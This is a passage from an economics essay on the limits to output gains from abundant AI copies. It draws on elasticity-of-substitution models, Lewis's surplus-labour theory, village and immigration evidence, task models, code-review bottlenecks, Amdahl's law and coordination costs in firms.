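Kording and Marinescu set σ, the elasticity of substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors, at 0.6. They have no direct measurement of it, so they take the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for capital and labour in manufacturing, because they consider capital similar to the physical input and labour similar to the intelligence input. Any value below 1 produces saturation in their model, so the saturation result is not evidence that σ is low.

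With Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, and with AI already doing all the intelligence tasks, 10 times as much AI raises output 2.2-fold, 100 times as much raises it 2.9-fold, and no amount can raise it more than 3.2-fold. This limit also depends on the weight given to the physical sector, which they chose for illustration. They also tried a lower weight, which raises the limit to 6.9 times the starting output, and a higher one, which reduces it to 1.9 times.

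They also assume that doubling the amount of AI slightly less than doubles the output of the intelligence sector. The exponent, 0.94, is McAdam and colleagues' estimate of returns to scale in professional services, before their correction for limited demand. Nearly all of the saturation comes from the low σ, since with this exponent alone, 100 times as much AI would still produce 76 times as much intelligence.

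Kording and Marinescu base the low σ partly on historical evidence. Computing became far cheaper in the 1990s and 2000s, yet information and communication technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth. A ceiling would explain this, but so would slow adoption or the small share of their budgets that companies spent on computers. Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence that cognitive ability declines slightly with earnings among the top 3% of earners, but a comparison between people is weak evidence on whether an economy with abundant intelligence would run short of machines.

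Kording and Marinescu also simulate rapid progress, with AI taking over all intelligence tasks within five years. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off, because physical capital and the number of people stay fixed. If the amount of AI doubles every two years and σ is 1.33, wages fall before automation is complete but afterwards keep rising without limit. They accept that σ could increase over time if technology turns physical tasks into virtual ones, as the pump maker's simulation would.

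### Equipment that AI and robots build

The ceiling applies to a fixed amount of physical inputs, and it doubles if they double. Kording and Marinescu treat these inputs as fixed because AI is getting cheaper much faster than capital is growing. They estimate that the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months, while the amount of capital in use in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. At that growth rate, the ceiling would double every 21 years, which is slow enough to ignore over a few years of rapid AI progress.

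But capital grew at 3.4% in an economy that relied on people to build it. Trammell and Korinek's review, which does not discuss Kording and Marinescu's model, describes economies in which machines build more machines. In such an economy, scarce equipment becomes a very good investment. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, adding a small amount of equipment at the start raises output by half the amount added. Once copies are abundant, it raises output by twice the amount added.

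In the earlier example, the economy grows 3.3% a year when $3 of equipment yields $1 of output, 25% of output is invested and 5% of the equipment wears out. If copies become so abundant that output reaches its ceiling at σ = 0.5, the same $3 of equipment yields $2, and growth rises to 11.7% a year before the cost of computers. The ceiling then doubles about every six years. Growth would be 6.2% a year with σ at 0.3 and 37% with σ at 0.7. So when AI and robots can build the equipment, a low σ still limits how fast the economy grows but no longer limits how large it can get.

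This calculation requires robots that can do the physical work, since otherwise a shortage of people would replace the shortage of equipment. Kording and Marinescu doubt that such robots will be cheap soon. They report that the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, so the price halved roughly every 13 years. The 2025 figure is partly a forecast, because their source dates from 2021. People also did most of the work of designing and building robots during this period, so the trend may be a poor guide to prices if AI and other robots did that work.

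If robots replace people in many physical jobs, Kording and Marinescu suggest relabelling the two sectors as a machine domain and a human domain. The ceiling in their model would then come from the tasks that still need people, and it would disappear if no such tasks remained. They consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and regulation might raise their cost further.

Nobody can build more land or ore, however. If σ between such natural resources and everything else is below 1, output has a ceiling again, and Trammell and Korinek point out that the resources' share of income would rise towards 100% as the economy approached it. If that share is 5% today and σ is 0.5, output could grow to at most 20 times its present level unless technology improved. Reaching that level would take about a century at 3% growth a year, or 27 years at 11.7%. The ceiling is again very sensitive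 to σ. It is 3.6 times present output for σ = 0.3 and about 1,100 times for σ = 0.7. The estimates of σ for labour and capital do not show which of these values is right for natural resources.

Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit will bind soon. They note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The rare-earth metals in electronics are also widespread in the Earth's crust, though mostly in low concentrations, and could be extracted with enough energy. Using either source takes a great deal of equipment, such as solar panels and machinery to process poor ore. An economy that could build its own equipment could supply this too, but each extra tonne of metal would probably need more equipment and energy than the last.

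## What abundant human labour did to wages and output

*Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (Lewis, 1954) set out the standard model of an economy with far more workers than it can usefully employ with its land and equipment. Lewis had in mind places like Egypt, India and Jamaica, where in large parts of the economy an extra worker added little or nothing to output. He thought that half of the dockworkers and porters could often have left without reducing output. Most businesses employed "messengers" who spent the day sitting outside office doors.

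People could live on such work because their income did not depend on their marginal product. On a family farm everyone eats from the same harvest, so each member gets roughly the average product, even if their own work adds nothing. Lewis called this part of the economy the subsistence sector. He called the part that uses machines and other built capital the capitalist sector. To attract people from the farms, a factory has to pay more than they could consume at home, usually at least 30% more by Lewis's estimate. If people on farms live on $100 a month, the factory might pay $130, and it has no reason to pay more as long as plenty of people want the job at that wage.

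The factory hires until the marginal product of labour has fallen to the wage. Suppose its output is K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is the number of workers. The marginal product of labour then depends only on the ratio of workers to capital, so at a constant wage the factory always chooses the same ratio. If it doubles its capital, it also doubles its workers, output and profits. The return on capital therefore doesn't fall as capital accumulates, for the same reason that it doesn't fall in an economy that can build its own workers.

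In Lewis's model, growth comes from capitalists reinvesting their profits, which make up a rising share of national income. He thought this could explain how a country that saved 4 or 5% of its income came to save 12 to 15%. The process lasts until the surplus of workers runs out, and until then wages stay flat and workers gain only by moving to better-paid jobs. Lewis regarded shortages of skilled workers as temporary, since employers or governments could train more, and he considered capital and natural resources the real bottlenecks.

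### A worker and an hour of work

A farm can lose a worker without losing any of its harvest, even when an extra hour of work would add to it, if the remaining workers put in longer days. *Peasants and Dualism with or without Surplus Labor* (Sen, 1966) distinguishes the marginal product of a worker from that of an hour of work. Suppose five family members each work six hours a day, or 30 hours in total, and the last hour still adds something to the harvest. If one of them leaves for a factory and the other four each work seven and a half hours, the farm still gets 30 hours of work and the same harvest, so the marginal product of the worker who left was zero even though that of an hour was positive.

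Whether the harvest shrinks when a family loses a worker depends on how much the others mind longer days. A family stops work when another hour would add less to the harvest than an hour's rest is worth to them. If rest is worth no more to them after seven hours than after six, they will make up all the lost time. If they get tired and value rest more, they will make up only part of it, and the harvest will shrink.

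### Removing workers from Indian villages

The economist Theodore Schultz tested the idea in 1964 using the influenza epidemic of 1918–19, which killed millions of people in India but left the fields intact. If many farm workers had a marginal product of zero, the deaths should have had little effect on farming. Schultz estimated that the epidemic reduced the agricultural workforce by about 8%, and that farmers sowed about 4% less land in 1919–20 than in 1916–17. He concluded that the lost workers had been productive. Taken at face value, and if output moved in line with the area sown, the figures imply an output elasticity of labour of about 0.5.

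Sen (1967), in *Surplus labour in India*, objected to Schultz's test. The theory concerns a family that loses one member and keeps the rest. An epidemic can kill every worker in one household and none in the next, and the neighbours may not be able to take over the empty farm before the next sowing. The area sown could therefore fall even if most families had labour to spare, which is a serious problem for the test.

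Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021), in *Labor Rationing*, had much better control over who left. Between 2014 and 2018 they ran an experiment in 60 villages in the Indian state of Odisha. They advertised two-to-four-week factory jobs within commuting distance and chose workers at random from the men who signed up. In half the villages they hired 24% of the male casual workforce on average, and in the other half no more than five men each. They compared wages and employment among the people who stayed behind.

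| Effect of hiring away about a quarter of the men | Slack months | Busier months |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage in the village | no detectable change | up 5% |
| Total paid work in the village | no detectable change | down 22% |
| Paid work per remaining man who had wanted a factory job | up 38% | no detectable change |

In the slack months, other men took over the work. Before the experiment, more men had wanted work at the going wage than there were jobs, and the surplus was at least as large as the quarter of the workforce that the factories hired. Many of these men had not looked unemployed, because they were working on their own farms or running small businesses. When paid jobs became available, villagers with little land cut the time they spent on their own farms by 64%.

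In the busier months, village employers had to pay more and got less work done. With α at 0.4 and everything else fixed, a 22% fall in labour would raise its marginal product by about 10%, but wages rose only about half that much. Extra labour may lose its value more slowly in these villages than the formula implies, and employers may also have put off some jobs until the men came back. Breza and colleagues left out the two busiest months of the year, when losing workers might have had a larger effect.

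Even the slack-season result does not show that additional workers were useless. Breza and colleagues count people as surplus only if employers would find them worth the going wage. These people lacked work because the wage did not fall far enough for employers to create jobs for everyone. Kaur (2019), in *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets*, offers a reason. In her survey in two Indian states, farm workers and employers regarded cuts in money wages as unfair and believed that workers would respond by working less hard. A village can therefore have a steady wage and many people without work, and the wage is then a poor guide to what one more worker would add.

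These findings support the part of Lewis's model in which employers can hire many more people without raising wages. They don't establish his stronger claim that output in the subsistence sector stays the same when people leave, because they cover wages and employment rather than harvests. Economists still disagree about how far the model holds. In *Labor Surplus Revisited*, Ranis (2011) defends the idea that custom or bargaining sets wages in the traditional sector, against critics who think wages there reflect the marginal product of labour.

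### When capital could follow the workers

The village experiment lasted only a few weeks, too short for employers to adjust their equipment. Israel had several years to adjust to an inflow of workers in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union relaxed its restrictions on emigration. Immigration increased Israel's population by 12% between 1990 and 1994. If the workforce grew by the same 12% and capital did not grow, the formula with α at 0.4 would predict a 7% rise in both output and the return on capital, and a 4% fall in wages.

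The economists Sarit Cohen and Chang-Tai Hsieh found that the wages of existing Israeli workers fell during the peak of immigration in 1990 and 1991, while the return on capital rose. The higher return led to an investment boom, which Israel financed by borrowing abroad. By 1997, both wages and the return on capital were back at their pre-immigration levels.

In a 2001 study, Rachel Friedberg found that wages grew more slowly in occupations that took in more immigrants, but immigrants may have ended up in those jobs because the jobs were already doing badly. When she instead predicted immigrants' occupations from the jobs they had held in the Soviet Union, she found no harm to existing workers' wages. Her result is compatible with the temporary fall in wages that Cohen and Hsieh found, because a comparison between occupations cannot detect a fall that affects all of them equally.

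Israel's experience suggests that diminishing returns to labour can be temporary when investment can rise in response. But Israel took several years to absorb 12% more people, and it could borrow from abroad. If the number of AI workers grew rapidly everywhere at once, the world would have no outside economy to borrow from and would have to supply the extra machines from its own production.

### When one more copy stops paying

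Lewis's hiring rule also applies to copies of an AI worker, with the running cost in place of the wage. That cost pays for chips and electricity rather than food and housing. The pump maker should keep adding copies until the marginal product of a copy falls to its running cost.

With equipment fixed and α at 0.4, the marginal product of a copy is proportional to N^(−0.4), where N is the number of copies. If the running cost falls to a tenth, the company can add copies until the marginal product has also fallen to a tenth. N therefore rises by a factor of 10^(1/0.4), or about 316, and output rises by a factor of 316^0.6, or about 32. Output per copy and the cost of each copy have both fallen to a tenth, so the company still spends 60% of its revenue on copies.

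The gain is far smaller if copies and equipment are strong complements. In the table, copies account for 60% of costs at the start and the equipment never changes. All figures are multiples of the starting values.

| σ | Copies, cost down tenfold | Output, cost down tenfold | Copies, cost down hundredfold | Output, cost down hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 31.6 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
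| 0.7 | 18.5 | 3.68 | 146 | 5.79 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 2.03 | 23.5 | 2.35 |

With σ at 0.5, a tenfold fall in cost doubles output, and the company spends about a third less on copies. A second tenfold fall adds little, because output is already close to its ceiling of 2.5. With σ at 2, the marginal product never drops below 60% of its starting value, so after a tenfold fall in cost the company would want as many copies as it could rent.

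These figures assume that the company can sell everything it makes at the same price. If a 1% price cut raises sales by only 4%, even with σ at 1 the company would stop at 66 times as many copies and 12 times the output. The supply of chips also matters. If copies became cheaper because each needed a tenth of the computing power, 316 times as many copies would still need 32 times as much computing power in total. One company might be able to rent that much, but if every company tried to, the price of computing would rise and adding copies would stop being profitable sooner.

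It is reasonable to assume that equipment is fixed in the short run, because at the rates Kording and Marinescu use, the price of AI falls tenfold in about 20 months while the American capital stock grows by only about 6%. But the incentive to build more equipment would be much stronger than it was in Israel. After a tenfold fall in the cost of copies, the return on an extra machine would be 32 times its original level with σ at 1, and about four times even with σ at 0.5.

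Lewis's surplus workers can stay on the family farm for generations with a marginal product of zero, because a family feeds its members whether or not the farm needs them. A company, by contrast, can shut down a copy that does not cover its running cost, so large numbers of idle copies are unlikely to last, except perhaps where the company pays a flat fee and running one more copy costs it nothing.

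In Lewis's model, what people can earn on the farm sets a minimum for factory wages. The cost of running an AI copy would instead set a maximum for human wages in any job the copy could do equally well, because no employer would have a reason to pay a person more. That maximum would rise if other users bid up the price of chips, because copies would then cost more to run.

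## Steps that still need people

Most jobs that an AI copy can partly do also include steps that it can't do, or that customers and regulators will accept only from a person. Economists study this with task models, which treat output as the result of many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. In these models, the output gained from adding more copies depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another.

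Suppose a new pump design takes an engineer 10 hours to draw and another 10 hours to check and sign off. Ten engineers, each working 40 hours, can complete 20 designs a week. If AI copies take over the drawing, the engineers can spend all 400 hours on checking, and the company completes 40 designs a week. Once there are enough copies to draw 40 designs a week, additional copies only lengthen the queue of unchecked drawings.

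Output doubles only if the engineers who used to draw can also check designs. If only five of the ten are qualified to sign off designs, and they already spend all their time doing so, output stays at 20 designs a week. Checking also has to take no longer than before. An engineer who did not draw up the design might need 15 hours to check it, and all ten engineers would then complete only about 27 designs a week.

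In this example nothing can replace the 10 hours of checking, so the elasticity of substitution σ between the two tasks is zero. The limit is higher if copies can, for instance, run extra simulations that leave the engineers less to check. If all tasks matter equally, and people are equally good at them and can move freely between those that remain, the limit is

highest possible output = (human share)^(−1/(1 − σ))

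where the human share is the fraction of tasks that still need people, and output is a multiple of what people produced when they did everything.

| Tasks that still need people | Limit with σ = 0 | Limit with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

With σ at 0.5, the limit in the first row is twice what it was when physical inputs made up half of costs, because people can move to the remaining tasks.

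### Automation in the past

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a task model to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* People or machines can do each task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. Every task is therefore a "weak link", meaning that even with unlimited output of some tasks, the others limit total output.

Jones and Tonetti use the model to work out how much of past productivity growth came from automation. A business hands a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that the productivity of machines grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and all other improvements combined. If wages and the price of machines stayed the same, a 5-point gap would let a machine do the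 task for less than 40% of the cost of a person after 20 years.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. Almost all the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears. If AI copies are like earlier machines, adding more of them to an unchanged set of tasks would eventually achieve little, and most of the gain would come from extending them to new tasks. This conclusion depends on σ being below 1, which Jones and Tonetti assume.

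They also simulate the future, with automation speeding up both production and research. Growth accelerates slowly for at least 75 years. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060. That adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in the first 20 years and 0.7 in the next 20. In one version, machines eventually take over so much that growth becomes explosive. In another, people keep a few tasks forever, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. Output per person is nearly the same in both for the first 75 years.

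Jones and Tonetti warn that the paper is very preliminary and that its numbers are likely to change. They consider the rate of automation the weakest part, because they estimated it by asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did in each industry at different dates. The simulation's parameters come from past automation, so it is a reasonable guide if AI spreads from task to task about as earlier machines did, but is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI took over most office work within a decade.

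### Machines and people in research

Benjamin Jones (not Tonetti's co-author) uses a similar model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) for a laboratory with a fixed budget. The laboratory can hire people or buy machines, including microscopes as well as AI. People can do every research task, but machines can do only some. The laboratory uses a machine for a task if it gets more done per dollar than a person would.

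In this model, making machines 1% better speeds up research by 1% multiplied by their share of the budget. If machines take 20% of spending, making them 10% better speeds up research by about 2%. Only the ratio of a machine's productivity to its cost matters, so halving the cost of running a copy has the same effect as doubling its productivity.

The benefit of improving machines further shrinks as they get better. Suppose machines can do half the tasks, σ is 0.5, and a dollar spent on machines initially achieves as much as a dollar spent on people. If machines become 100 times as cost-effective, research goes 3.3 times as fast. The laboratory then needs to spend only 9% of its budget on machines, so making them another 10% more cost-effective speeds up research by less than 1%. Even if machines were free, research would go only 4 times as fast as it did originally. But if machines could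 do three-quarters of the tasks instead of half, and were 100 times as cost-effective as people, research would go 9.5 times as fast.

### Code review

Code review is a step of this kind that software companies already have. A programmer proposes a change to a program in a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

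Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues think these understate a benefit that grows with use.

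Spending on AI grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Taken at face value, these figures imply an output elasticity of about 0.18. The true figure is probably higher, because the bills exclude an earlier tool the company was phasing out and the typical pull request became larger. The study measures the effect of more AI assistance, not of a controlled increase in the number of copies, and the models improved over the same months.

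Reviewers could not keep up as the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month.

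These figures give a rough estimate of how much human review could have limited output. The number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment grew by a factor of 3.1 × 21/39, or about 1.7. If the company had required comments on the same share of changes as before, and reviewers had commented on no more changes than they actually did, the total could have grown only 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. The company avoided this limit by requiring less from people. It is unclear whether it lost anything by doing so. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects and does not show how hard the code will be to maintain.

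People also seem to review less of the code in public AI projects when developers use more automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organizations on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, although this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so automation explains at most part of the difference.

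Outside software, workers report spending much of their time with AI correcting its output. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026), 6,000 people surveyed in the United States, Britain and Australia said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again. If the 11 hours don't already subtract this time, the net saving is under five hours. A company that sells AI to businesses sponsors the institute that ran the survey.

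### Scientists who check AI output

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a further result from the survey, that 46% of the respondents who gain time from AI use over a quarter of it to check what the AI produced. For more than half of these scientists, then, checking takes up a quarter or less of the time saved. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, however, and describe people using AI as an assistant, not one person supervising hundreds of copies.

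Checking takes more effort when the work is harder. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) is an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checks or revisions. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request called for more scientific expertise.

Later stages of research may limit progress more than checking does. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half the scientists in the Google survey had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Many of those tests need laboratory equipment as well as people. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that its AI agent Co-Scientist took two days to suggest five explanations for the spread of antibiotic resistance among certain bacteria. The microbiologist José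 Penadés recognized the first as the one his team had spent most of a decade working out. Without his team's work, he would still have had five hypotheses to test.

Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Speeding up these activities can save no more than the time they take. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a project in which reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing them 100 times as fast would shorten the project by less than 5%.

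### Whether the human steps shrink fast enough

AI can take over some of the human steps, but others still need people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was soon reviewing more pull requests than people were. In mathematics, computers can check a proof line by line if it is written in a suitable formal language. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 to translate it into such a language and check it. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the computer had checked the same statement OpenAI claimed to have proved, and their review was unfinished weeks later.

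Output growth depends on how fast the human share falls in proportion to its current size. With σ at zero, cutting the share from 50% to 40% raises the limit on output by a quarter, while cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles the limit. If the number of copies doubles every six months, the human share has to halve every six months for output to keep pace, falling from 50% to below 2% in two and a half years. With σ at 0.5, it would have to halve only once a year.

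The human work of checking could shrink this quickly if people were willing to check only a sample. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran groups of AI agents that within weeks produced more research than they could review in months. They propose that agents do the reviewing while people audit a sample of the results and publish the error rate. The sample does not have to grow with output. If people check 300 results chosen at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, whether the agents produced 10,000 results or a million. This would suit routine findings that somebody will test again before relying on them, but it would not be enough for pumps in a chemical plant, where a single bad design could kill someone.

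Other human steps may be harder to reduce. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite Jacky Liang's argument that the human effort a project needs is proportional to how much of it is new, and that more capable agents do not change this. If so, better AI would shorten routine projects much more than original ones. Some steps also need a person for reasons unrelated to ability. If the law requires an engineer to read each pump design for an hour before signing it, the company's ten engineers can approve at most 400 a week. That is 20 times what they completed before AI, but better copies could not raise it further.

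## Splitting one job among many: serial steps, communication and management

Even if AI copies can do every step of a job, some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a new pump takes one worker 20 weeks to develop, with 19 weeks of drawing and calculation followed by one week on the test rig. Two workers who share the drawing and calculation can finish in 10.5 weeks, and a hundred can finish in 1.19 weeks if they divide the work perfectly. Adding more workers can never bring the total below one week, because the test still takes that long.

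If a fraction s of a job is serial, N workers need s + (1 − s)/N of the time that one worker needs, so

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

This formula is known as Amdahl's law. For the pump, s is 5%, so 100 workers are 16.8 times as fast as one, and the limit is 1/s, or 20 times. The first 20 workers already achieve a 10.3-fold speed-up. With 100 on the job, 1% more workers speed it up by only 0.16%. (This is the earlier formula for copies and equipment with σ at 0.5, except that the fixed input now has a weight of 5%.)

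Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers carried out were "housekeeping" to manage data, and these seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size, so extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. He concluded that work on parallel processing would be wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. His paper has no equations, and according to *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020), the formula known as Amdahl's law came later.

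Software projects have serial steps too. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that planning takes a third of the schedule, writing code a sixth and testing half. If programmers could share only the coding, an unlimited number of them would finish just 1.2 times as fast as one programmer. In practice they can also share some of the planning and testing, but Brooks thought debugging was largely sequential.

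### Larger jobs for larger teams

Amdahl's law describes a job of fixed size. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), Gustafson reported on three physics programs that Sandia National Laboratories ran on 1,024 processors. Serial work took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200, but Gustafson reported 1,016 to 1,021. He argued that people usually use a larger computer to run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, rather than to run the same problem faster, while serial steps such as loading the program take no longer than before.

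The pump maker could likewise give 100 workers the full 20 weeks to develop a more ambitious pump. If the test still takes one week, they can do 1,900 weeks' worth of drawing and calculation in the other 19 weeks. One worker would need 1,901 weeks for the whole job, about 95 times as long.

Shi (1996) argues in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical. They seem to disagree because they measure the serial share differently. The test is 5% of the team's 20 weeks but only about 0.05% of the 1,901 weeks that one worker would need. With this smaller figure, Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of 95.

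The larger job has to be worth doing. A customer who needs an ordinary pump by next month gains nothing from it. The serial part also has to stay the same size. If the 100 workers produce 100 rival designs and the company has one rig, testing them all takes 100 weeks.

Often a company has many separate jobs and doesn't need to split any of them. Twenty workers could each develop their own pump and take turns on the rig. If they stagger their work so that the rig is never idle, the company gets 20 pumps every 20 weeks, or 20 times one worker's output. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) shows that Amdahl's formula describes the worst case of such a queue, in which all 20 workers need the rig at once and wait for the last test before starting again. Output is then only 10.3 times one worker's. Even with perfect staggering, a 21st worker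 adds nothing until the company buys a second rig, because 20 workers already keep the first one fully busy.

### The cost of keeping in touch

So far the workers have not had to talk to each other. Brooks wrote that people and months are interchangeable only for jobs like reaping wheat, where nobody needs to know what the others are doing. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, a team of N has

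links = N(N − 1)/2

Three workers have 3 links, 10 have 45 and 100 have 4,950. If the team shares the work of maintaining these links equally, the time each worker spends on it grows in proportion to N − 1. Gunther's formula allows for this:

speed-up = N/(1 + s(N − 1) + cN(N − 1))

Here c is the time that each additional worker adds to the job, as a fraction of the time one worker would need. When c is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. The speed-up is greatest when N is √((1 − s)/c), and adding workers beyond that number slows the job down. Gunther compares this to Brooks's warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

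Suppose c is 0.001. If the 20 weeks are 40-hour weeks, each extra worker adds only 48 minutes to the job.

| Workers | Speed-up with serial steps only (s = 0.05) | Speed-up with communication as well (c = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

The fastest team has about 31 workers. A team of 100 spends about two weeks of its time on communication and finishes later, and a team of 1,000 would take longer than a single worker.

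These values of s and c are only for illustration. The communication overhead would be hard to notice in a trial with 10 workers, where it reduces the speed-up only from 6.9 to 6.5, but the same value of c makes a team of 100 much slower.

### Divisions, specialists and managers

Large organisations can function because most of their members don't have to talk to each other. One way to arrange this is to divide a product into parts and agree in advance on how they fit together. The team designing a pump's motor then needs to know the size and speed of the shaft, but not how another team designs the casing. If 100 workers form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs who have to talk falls from 4,950 to 495.

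Brooks originally rejected this approach for software. On OS/360, every programmer received all the project's documents, which came to more than 10,000 pages. In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) accepted the computer scientist David Parnas's view that programmers work best when they don't see the inside of other people's modules. But if the agreed boundaries turn out to be wrong, for example because the motor needs a thicker shaft, several teams have to redo their work.

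Coordination also limits how far workers should specialise. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy 1994, first published in 1992) models workers who all start with the same ability. Each member of a larger team has fewer tasks and becomes better at them, but also loses more to coordination. Suppose each member of a team of n produces n^0.3 and loses 0.02n to coordination. Net output per member is then highest in a team of 48, or 129 if the coordination loss is halved. Becker and Murphy point out that most paediatricians don't specialise in one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists.

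A related solution is to pass on only the difficult problems. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm in which ordinary workers learn to solve the common problems and specialists deal with the rest. The pump maker's support staff might handle nine out of ten enquiries and send the tenth to an engineer. Few people then need to learn to solve the rare problems, but a customer who has one must wait while the staff pass it to an engineer.

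Managers can also replace most direct communication. If each manager oversees ten people, 1,000 workers need 111 managers and 1,110 links, instead of 499,500 links between every pair of workers. But instructions can change on the way down. Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) models a firm that loses some control at every layer. If 90% of what a manager intends reaches the people directly below, 73% reaches the bottom of a firm with 1,000 workers and 53% reaches the bottom of one with a million. The larger firm has 1,000 times as many workers but gets only 729 times as much useful work from them, an output elasticity of about 0.95. This loss is much smaller than when everyone talks to everyone. Loss of control limits the firm's size only when another worker's useful work no longer covers the cost of employing and managing them.

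The loss of control also depends on how managers supervise. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied to Williamson that additional layers of management need not limit the size of a firm if workers can't tell when someone is checking on them, but that loss of control may limit it if they can.

In 1978 the economist Robert Lucas offered another explanation for the size of firms. In his model each firm has one manager, whose ability to oversee is limited, so output grows more slowly than the firm's staff and equipment. If output were proportional to those inputs raised to the power 0.85, doubling both would multiply output by about 1.8. Workers and equipment are therefore spread over many firms, and the more talented managers run the larger ones.

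How many people each manager should oversee depends partly on what managers cost. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (Keren and Levhari, 1979) weighs managers' wages against delays in decisions. Suppose 4,096 workers send reports upward and each manager needs an hour for each person directly below. If managers oversee 16 people each, the firm needs 273 managers in three layers, and information takes 48 hours to reach the top. If they oversee four each, it takes 24 hours, but the firm needs 1,365 managers.

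### What copying changes

Many of these costs exist because people take years to learn a job and can be in only one place. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) considers companies without those limits, in which AIs do all the work. He argues that people underestimate the collective advantages of AI workers, which include copying whole teams as well as individuals. He was only 25% sure that his description was roughly right.

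The clearest saving is in training. In an example from *The Mythical Man-Month*, three people have four months to do a job that should take 12 person-months. After two months they have done only three person-months of work, so nine remain, and their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training the newcomers while the other two keep working. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain, and the five people have one month left. If the newcomers were AI copies that already knew the project, all five workers could spend the last two months on the job. They could do ten person-months of work, enough to finish the remaining nine and spend one on dividing the job again.

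A whole organisation could grow faster for the same reason. The *Notes and References* to Brooks's book cite an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can increase its staff by 30% a year without strain. Growing from 100 people to 1,000 at that rate takes almost nine years.

Copying may also make it easier to move work between teams. Brooks had seen about half a dozen attempts to move a project from one laboratory to another, and all failed. Even with good documents and some of the original staff, the new team in effect started again. New AI copies would start with everything in the old team's files, but would lack anything nobody had recorded.

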